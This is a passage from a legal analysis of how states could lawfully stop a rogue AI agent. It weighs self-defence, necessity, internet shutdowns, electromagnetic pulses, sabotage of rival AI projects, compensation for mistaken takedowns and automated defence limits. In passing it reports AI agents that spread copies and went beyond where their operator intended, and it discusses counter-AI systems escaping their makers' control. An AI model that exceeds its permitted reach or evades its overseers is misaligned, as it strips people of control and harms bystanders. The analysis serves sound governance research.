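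In 2014 the United States relied on the doctrine to attack the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada and Australia made similar arguments. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected. Russia had used the doctrine in 2002 to justify action against Chechen rebels in Georgia, but in 2014 it insisted on the host government's consent or the Security Council's approval. Its reversal suggests that governments judge the doctrine partly by who uses it.

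Supporters argue that a state under attack cannot be expected to wait for a host that will not or cannot act. Critics answer that nobody outside checks the victim's judgment that the host has failed. France has expressly rejected the doctrine for cyber operations, and O'Meara concludes that it is not clearly established law.

Terranova would drop the word "unable" where AI is involved. Poor countries are the least likely to be able to stop an advanced AI system, so the current doctrine would expose them to foreign attack most often, even if they were trying to help. Under her proposal, a victim would have no right to use force against an agent in a host state that cannot stop it. This is a serious drawback if the attack is killing people, although the victim could still ask for the host state's consent or plead necessity for an intrusion short of force.

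Terranova's concern applies to rich countries too. Even OpenAI needed days to find every copy of an agent on its own computers. If a state is "unable" whenever it cannot find every copy within hours, almost any country could qualify, including the United States.

### How soon, and how much force?

Most scholars accept that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, but state practice is inconclusive. Nearly everyone rejects using force against a threat that might develop later. O'Meara distinguishes code that would only make a later attack possible from actions that show an attack is coming.

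As with necessity, some writers would let a state act at its last chance to prevent the harm. O'Meara warns that this invites abuse if a government can claim its last chance comes long before the attack.

Self-defence also has its own tests of necessity and proportionality. Force must be a last resort, so it is unlawful if a firewall, a software patch or a phone call to the hosting company would stop the attack. The responder must aim at the source of the attack. O'Meara notes that a self-copying program may fail this test because it can spread to computers unconnected to the attacker.

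A proportionate response uses no more force than the defence requires. It need not resemble the attack, so a state could in principle answer a cyberattack with a missile. But the state must count all the harm its response does to civilians and other states, including indirect harm. Military and civilian traffic often share the same cables, satellites and routers, so even a small operation may have effects that nobody can calculate beforehand. O'Meara thinks this may make some cyber weapons impossible to use lawfully.

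### RAND's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three measures that the United States might take alone against an agent that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. He reviewed the technical evidence on each measure and listed the assumptions that would have to hold. He ran no experiments, did not estimate deaths or costs, and left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He told Vox, for *How to kill a rogue AI*, that people suggest "wild options" without asking whether they would work.

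A **counter-AI** could take two forms. "Digital vermin", as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves onto computers around the world and use up the processing power the rogue agent needs. A "hunter-killer" would find the agent and delete it. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue agent would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter-killer might need so much independence to win that its makers could lose control of it too.

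Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. The break-ins of 2026 make the hacking part less speculative. They give no reason to think the tools could be controlled, since OpenAI's agents also went where their operator had not intended.

**Shutting down the internet.** Vermeer examined three ways of doing this:

- *Routing.* Networks continually tell one another which routes lead where. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States.
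- *Names.* Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Stored copies would keep most websites reachable for about a day, and an agent could simply use the numerical addresses.
- *Physical connections.* There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

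Any of these would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that run critical infrastructure. None would delete the agent, so people would still have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces a pulse that can burn out electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

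The effect of an electromagnetic pulse on the agent is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the computers in a data centre might survive while the electricity grid outside failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an agent that has spread worldwide, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. His paper is a preliminary study of extreme cases, but the legal analysis supports the same conclusions, because the measures with the widest reach also harm the largest number of states that have done nothing wrong.

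### Which legal ground could cover them?

The table is based on the assumptions that the United States acts without the Security Council's approval and that self-defence is available only against a state or group responsible for an armed attack. The International Law Commission did not settle how far self-defence can excuse harm to other states.

| Measure | Most plausible legal ground | Main obstacle |
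|---|---|---|
| Counter-AI that enters only chosen servers | Consent, or necessity towards each host state | The United States must justify itself separately to every host |
| Counter-AI that spreads by itself | Necessity, in an extreme emergency | Nobody can say in advance which states it will affect |
| Disconnecting American networks from the rest of the world | A state's control over its own communications | Copies abroad keep running, and foreign users lose services |
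| Disabling exchanges or cables abroad | Consent, or necessity in an extreme emergency | Serious harm to essential services in uninvolved states |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Probably none towards uninvolved states | Massive harm to civilians, and the risk of nuclear war |

A state has the most freedom over its own connections. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, lets a member suspend its international service if it immediately notifies the other members. That doesn't entitle it to disable equipment in another country. An 1884 convention makes it an offence to deliberately break an undersea cable in peacetime.

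The pulse may violate a 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear test explosions, "or any other nuclear explosion", in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. President Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty did not limit the use of nuclear weapons in defence of the United States. The United States could make the same argument against an attacking state, but the argument would be much weaker against a neutral country whose hospitals had lost power because of the pulse.

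In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. A government facing a rogue agent might rely on this uncertainty. It could also plead necessity, arguing that the agent would have destroyed the affected countries anyway, so the pulse protected their essential interests as well as the government's own. That is the best argument available, but it requires strong evidence that the agent would cause such a catastrophe and that the pulse would stop it. Vermeer's findings make it very hard to show that the pulse would stop the agent.

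### Sabotaging a rival's AI project in advance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to intervene much earlier, sabotaging any rival that tries to gain dominance by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

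Researchers at RAND called threats to sabotage a bid for total dominance "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the bid is the coercive act and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. This is reasonable as a description of strategy, but self-defence in law requires an armed attack or at least an imminent one, and training a powerful model is neither.

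Israel made a comparable argument after it bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, saying it was defending itself against nuclear weapons Iraq would later build. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Supporters of MAIM could answer that superintelligence might give the other side no chance to respond later. But a government would have to guess what the system could do, when it would be ready and how its owner would use it, and the imminence requirement is meant to exclude that kind of speculation.

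Milder sabotage avoids the ban on force but has other legal problems. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, says corrupting a rival's training data is unlikely to amount to force, so the saboteur would not need to claim self-defence. The sabotage might still breach the rival's sovereignty. It might also be unlawful intervention, because its purpose is to make another government abandon a policy it is free to choose. Suspending a rogue agent does not have that purpose. The saboteur also could not justify the sabotage as a countermeasure unless the rival had already broken international law.

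Threats of force may themselves be unlawful. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits a state from threatening force that it could not lawfully use, so a public warning that it will bomb data centres could breach the Charter even if it never attacks. Deterrence depends on such threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states will be left with only the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

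The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* that the strategy lacks clear limits that rivals could monitor. This is a legal weakness as well as a strategic one, because a state cannot show that its attack on a project was a last resort if nobody can identify the point at which the project becomes intolerable.

### What the Security Council could authorise

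The Security Council can authorise measures that no state could lawfully take alone. Once it determines under Article 39 of the Charter that there is a threat to peace, Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, which expressly include interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". If those measures would be inadequate, Article 42 lets it authorise military action. UN members must carry out its binding decisions.

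The Council could therefore order every state to suspend copies of an agent, allow foreign specialists to access servers if the host fails to act, or order a temporary cut in international connections. It would not have to prove who launched the agent. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, even though no one was directing the virus.

The main obstacle is political. A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and either country could block a resolution against an agent that one of its own companies had released, or refuse to let foreign specialists into its data centres.

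The Council may also act too slowly, which is why O'Meara thinks turning to it may be unrealistic. It can act quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began, 2 August 1990, but did not authorise force to drive Iraq out until 29 November. An order would also achieve little in a country whose officials lacked the legal power or technical staff to carry it out.

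Vague wording in a Security Council resolution can create further disputes. In 2015 the Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the Islamic State, in compliance with international law. This wording did not clearly authorise force, but France, Denmark and Norway cited Council resolutions to support their operations in Syria. A resolution on a rogue agent should specify which systems states may enter, whether they may delete anything, and when the permission ends.

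Before an emergency, the UN Security Council could require all states to have officials who can suspend a dangerous agent at any hour, much as it required them in 2004 to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. A permanent member might accept that general duty more readily than an order aimed at one of its own companies.

### The water utility: copies in thirty states

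Suppose copies of the agent are running in thirty states, and any one copy can keep attacking the American water utility. The United States sends its evidence to all thirty governments. Within four hours, 24 have suspended their copies, three are still trying, two have not replied and one has refused.

The United States has no reason to enter the 24 countries that have acted. It could plead necessity towards the other six only if they could not act before the deadline and it had a realistic plan to suspend all six copies. The country that refused might also face countermeasures if it had a binding duty to act. Self-defence would add little to the legal case, because suspending the copies would probably not involve force.

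Self-defence would matter if the agent's last copy were in a data centre that American specialists could not access remotely. A missile strike might stop the agent, but it could also kill staff and cut off thousands of other customers. With water tankers and bottled water available, the strike would almost certainly be disproportionate. The case for force would be stronger if the agent were shutting down water and hospitals across a continent, many people were dying, and the host government had knowingly refused to switch off the building's power.

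Cutting off shared networks would be even harder to justify. If the copies need the internet to reach the utility, the utility can unplug its own connection without harming anyone abroad. If the agent has already left a working copy inside the plant, cutting cables between continents will not stop that copy.

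## What follows if the responder is mistaken or harms bystanders?

A responder with sound legal grounds for disabling an agent may still disable the wrong thing. If the responder is a state, it will often be responsible under international law for an honest mistake. The people who lost service may still have nobody to sue.

### How a response goes wrong

Suppose American investigators trace the attack on the water utility to a London server and blame the customer who rents it. The customer may be another victim, whose server the agent is using as a relay. OpenAI's agents used a Modal customer's application this way. Disabling the London server would then harm a bystander and might not stop the agent. Blaming the wrong operator can also lead a government to take countermeasures against a state that had nothing to do with the attack.

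The investigators may also disable the wrong machine. Cloud companies reassign internet addresses from one customer to another, so an address copied from an old log may now belong to someone else. Even if the investigators find the right server, switching it off cuts off anyone else who uses it.

A lawful agent can look like a rogue one. Security firms use AI agents to break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. If the utility's owner had hired such a firm without telling the control room, the engineers on duty would see what looked like an attack.

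Deleting an agent may also destroy the evidence the responder needs to show that it was right.

### Does an honest mistake excuse a state?

A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", according to the International Law Commission's commentary, quoted by Schmitt. Suppose the United States suspends an agent on a Swiss server because it believes Swiss officials have refused to help, but they have already called the hosting company. Switzerland has committed no breach, so the American operation is wrongful even if the belief was reasonable.

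Most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts agreed with the Commission, partly because they did not want countermeasures to proliferate. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake, arguing that states must be able to defend themselves against attacks of every size.

The experts were more forgiving about self-defence. They thought a reasonable mistake about the need to use force would excuse a state, because failing to answer an armed attack can be disastrous. Schmitt, citing the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, finds some support for this in state practice. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, thinking it was an attacking fighter, and several governments seemed to accept that such a mistake might not be unlawful. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal responsibility.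 But in *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective", which leaves little room to excuse a mistake.

Schmitt thinks a mistake should excuse a state only if the rule it broke requires intent, as the ban on intervention does. Reparation is due only for a wrongful act, so excusing the mistake would leave its victim to bear the loss. His view is persuasive for operations on foreign servers, because a government confident enough to enter another country's server should be prepared to pay if it is wrong. A mistake about the law is no excuse on any of these views, so a state could not defend a missile strike by saying it honestly believed a minor outage legally counted as an armed attack.

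Whether a mistaken state can still plead necessity depends largely on what it got wrong. A mistake about who runs the agent need not matter, because the plea doesn't depend on anyone's responsibility. A wrong forecast that the water supply would fail may also support the plea if the evidence available at the time established the danger. Entering the wrong server is much harder to excuse, because nothing done there could have saved the water supply. The Commission's commentary treats the other excuses the same way as countermeasures, so a state should not count on leniency.

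If a countermeasure against one state accidentally and permanently disables equipment in another, the second state can complain. Necessity can excuse harm to an uninvolved state, but not serious harm to its essential interests. Schmitt adds that the responding state remains responsible for harm that serious even if it did not foresee it.

### Who pays?

If the plea fails, Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires full reparation. The responding state must, as far as possible, restore what it disabled. It must also pay for the remaining financial loss, including lost profits that the injured side can prove, and it may owe an apology. It may owe less compensation if the injured side's negligence contributed to the damage.

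If the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state owes compensation for "any material loss". The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains that a state might otherwise protect its own interests at an innocent state's expense. The Commission set no formula and expected the states concerned to negotiate.

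Tribunals have disagreed about whether a state that acts out of necessity must compensate those it harms. In the Argentine cases, the *CMS* tribunal said that even a valid plea of necessity would not remove the duty to compensate, whereas the *LG&E* tribunal made investors bear the losses they suffered while the necessity lasted. The *CMS* approach is fairer to the customers of a shared server, who had no part in the emergency and so have a much stronger claim to compensation than a state whose own breach justified a countermeasure.

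The best-known domestic case on the same question is *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, in which a crew kept a ship tied to a dock during a storm, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the ship damaged the dock. The court said the shipowner had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. The shipowner would have owed nothing, the court said, if the ropes had snapped without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of storms.

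Under the majority's reasoning, someone who knowingly shuts down a shared server to save a water supply should compensate the server's other customers. The dissent would be more relevant if those customers had signed contracts allowing emergency shutdowns.

American courts have treated officials more leniently. In 1849 San Francisco's chief magistrate had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's highest court held that the owners could not recover their losses from him. A private engineer who damages a server in an emergency may therefore have to pay when an official would not.

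### Government immunity

A warrant can make an official's entry into a computer lawful, but people harmed by a mistake may still get no compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, with exceptions that include many discretionary decisions. In 2017 an FBI team with a warrant raided the wrong house in Atlanta. The Supreme Court revived the residents' lawsuit in 2025 but left a lower court to decide whether the exception for discretionary decisions protected the government. The same question might arise if an FBI officer logged into the wrong server.

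Foreign bystanders have even less protection. The Act excludes claims arising in a foreign country, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake happened in the United States. A London shop that lost its website because of an error made in Ohio would probably have no claim under the Act.

The shop would also struggle to sue the United States in Britain. The State Immunity Act 1978 lets people sue a foreign state over personal injury or damage to tangible property caused by an act in Britain, but the loss of an online service does not clearly count as either. The shop may have to rely on the British government to seek compensation on its behalf.

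A private company that obtains a court order has no such immunity, but American courts generally limit what a wrongly restrained defendant can recover to the security the company posted. That security is meant to compensate the defendant, so it may do little for the defendant's customers.

### Microsoft and No-IP

In June 2014 a court let Microsoft take over part of No-IP, a service Vitalwerks runs from Nevada, to stop two families of malware, and Microsoft cut off many of No-IP's innocent customers. No-IP gives a computer a permanent name on the internet even if its numerical address keeps changing. Many customers use it to reach machines at home, but hackers used it to stay in contact with infected computers.

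Microsoft applied for an order on 19 June without notifying No-IP. On 26 June a federal judge in Nevada gave Microsoft control of the system that directs traffic for 23 No-IP domains. According to the order, quoted in Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling*, Microsoft was likely to show that Vitalwerks, No-IP's operator, had negligently enabled the hackers and had leased out names containing Microsoft's trademarks.

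Microsoft had listed more than 18,400 malicious names and was supposed to block only those, letting all other traffic through. Krebs on Security (2014) reports that No-IP learned of the case at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when its chief executive received the order at his front door. By then No-IP's customers were losing service because Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic.

No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that the takeover disrupted nearly 5 million names and 1.8 million customers. Microsoft attributed the failure to a technical error and gave no figure, telling eWeek that "some customers" had temporarily lost service (*No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). If No-IP's total is right, the names Microsoft had listed as malicious made up less than one in 200 of those that stopped working. No-IP said only about 2,000 of the listed names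 were still active. One customer wrote on No-IP's blog that he relied on the service for the cameras he used to check on his infirm mother.

Microsoft said it had fixed the problem by the morning of 1 July, but No-IP disputed this. On 2 July Microsoft agreed to return the domains. No-IP had all of them back by 3 July, and service recovered within a day. The companies then settled and agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. In their joint statement, No-IP's *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the hackers and expressed regret to customers. The statement doesn't mention compensation.

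The two companies also disagreed about whether the seizure had been necessary. Microsoft had told the judge that No-IP consistently failed to prevent abuse. No-IP answered that an email to its abuse team would have been enough, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, told Krebs on Security that No-IP had always been responsive. The judge could not weigh these accounts because she had heard only from Microsoft.

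The order's terms were narrow, but it was safe only if Microsoft could redirect an enormous amount of traffic. Before letting someone take over a service that a rogue agent shares with other customers, a judge should require a test on a small part of the traffic and a way to return control immediately if the takeover fails.

### Responses at machine speed

Governments may want defensive AI systems to disable an attacking agent before a human can react. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja imagines a system called Chaos that protects a country's government networks and critical infrastructure. If Chaos can't block an attack, it traces the source and disrupts the foreign computers behind it. Few states would consider the tracing unlawful, but the disruption could violate sovereignty or even amount to a use of force.

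Officials would have to make several legal judgements before switching on such a system, or leave those judgements to it. The table adapts Haataja's analysis to a rogue agent.

| Judgement | What officials can decide in advance | What depends on the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | How much evidence the system needs before it acts against a server | Whether the server is only a relay, and whether any state is responsible |
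| Threshold | Which measurable harms trigger a response, such as loss of pump control | Whether the harm amounts to an armed attack or a grave peril |
| Alternatives | That the system must try blocking first and alert the host state | Whether the host state is about to act |
| Proportionality | That the system may only suspend a process, and for how long | Who else depends on that process or server |

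Haataja thinks that officials can program some of these judgements, but that others involve politics and strategy, which are hard to code. Suppose Chaos finds dormant foreign malware in the controls of a dam. To judge whether an attack was imminent, it would have to consider relations between the two countries as well as the malware's code. It would also have to explain why deleting the malware from the dam's own computers was not enough.

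The main argument for automatic disabling is speed. Margulies points out that seconds can determine whether a defender contains an intrusion or suffers devastating damage, and that overly strict limits on the response reward whoever strikes first. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid that must isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. Human approval can also be a formality if the official has five seconds to read a recommendation and no way to check it.

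An automatic system can repeat one mistake on thousands of machines before anyone notices. Two such systems might each treat the other's defence as an attack. Margulies supports automatic responses under certain conditions but warns that small changes in input can arbitrarily change what autonomous software does. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2020, but they still rely on someone to supply information about what the host state's officials are doing.

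Yazdinejad and colleagues would set the limits beforehand. The operator of a defensive system would list the actions it may take alone, the equipment it may never touch, how long its measures may last, and what it does if its sensors fail. The system would have to ask a human, or restrict itself to safer actions, whenever

t > T, or confidence < τ<sub>C</sub>, or risk > τ<sub>R</sub>, or externality > τ<sub>X</sub>.

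Here *t* is how long the system has been acting alone and *T* is the limit on that time. The other three conditions use limits chosen by the operator and regulators for the system's confidence in its assessment, the estimated risk of its action, and the effect on outsiders. Any one of the four conditions is enough to bring in a human.

Under this rule, a grid operator could still isolate its own substation automatically, but halting a process on a foreign server would almost certainly exceed the limit on outside effects. Requiring approval there is sensible, because the case for millisecond reactions is strongest on the defender's own network, where the law already allows wide freedom. The water utility has six hours, plenty of time for an official to approve one suspension.

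If an agent copies itself every few seconds, nobody could approve each suspension separately. With the host states' consent, an official could instead approve a one-hour plan that lets the system suspend, but not delete, matching copies in named data centres. Haataja suggests similar limits on time and place, including software that erases itself after a set period.

### The records a responder should keep

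A state that pleads necessity must justify what it did, and a bystander seeking compensation must show what the responder damaged. Both need records from the time. A responder should keep:

- the logs that led it to the server, including evidence that pointed to someone else
- a complete copy of the agent and its recent activity, made before changing anything if time allows
- every request to the operator, hosting company and host state, with the time of each reply
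- the name of the person who approved the action, the legal ground, and the alternatives that person rejected
- every command sent to the server, its result, and the time the responder left
- which other services were running on the server before and after, and any losses their owners reported

For an automatic response, Yazdinejad and colleagues would also require a record linking each event to the data the system received, its assessment and its action. The record should identify the model version and the rules in force. They want the logs cryptographically protected and detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct the decision.

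The responder should send the host state a protected copy of these records as soon as the emergency allows, removing only what would expose other victims' data or help the agent's operator hide remaining copies of the agent. If the responder holds the only copy of the records, the host state cannot independently check that nobody altered it.
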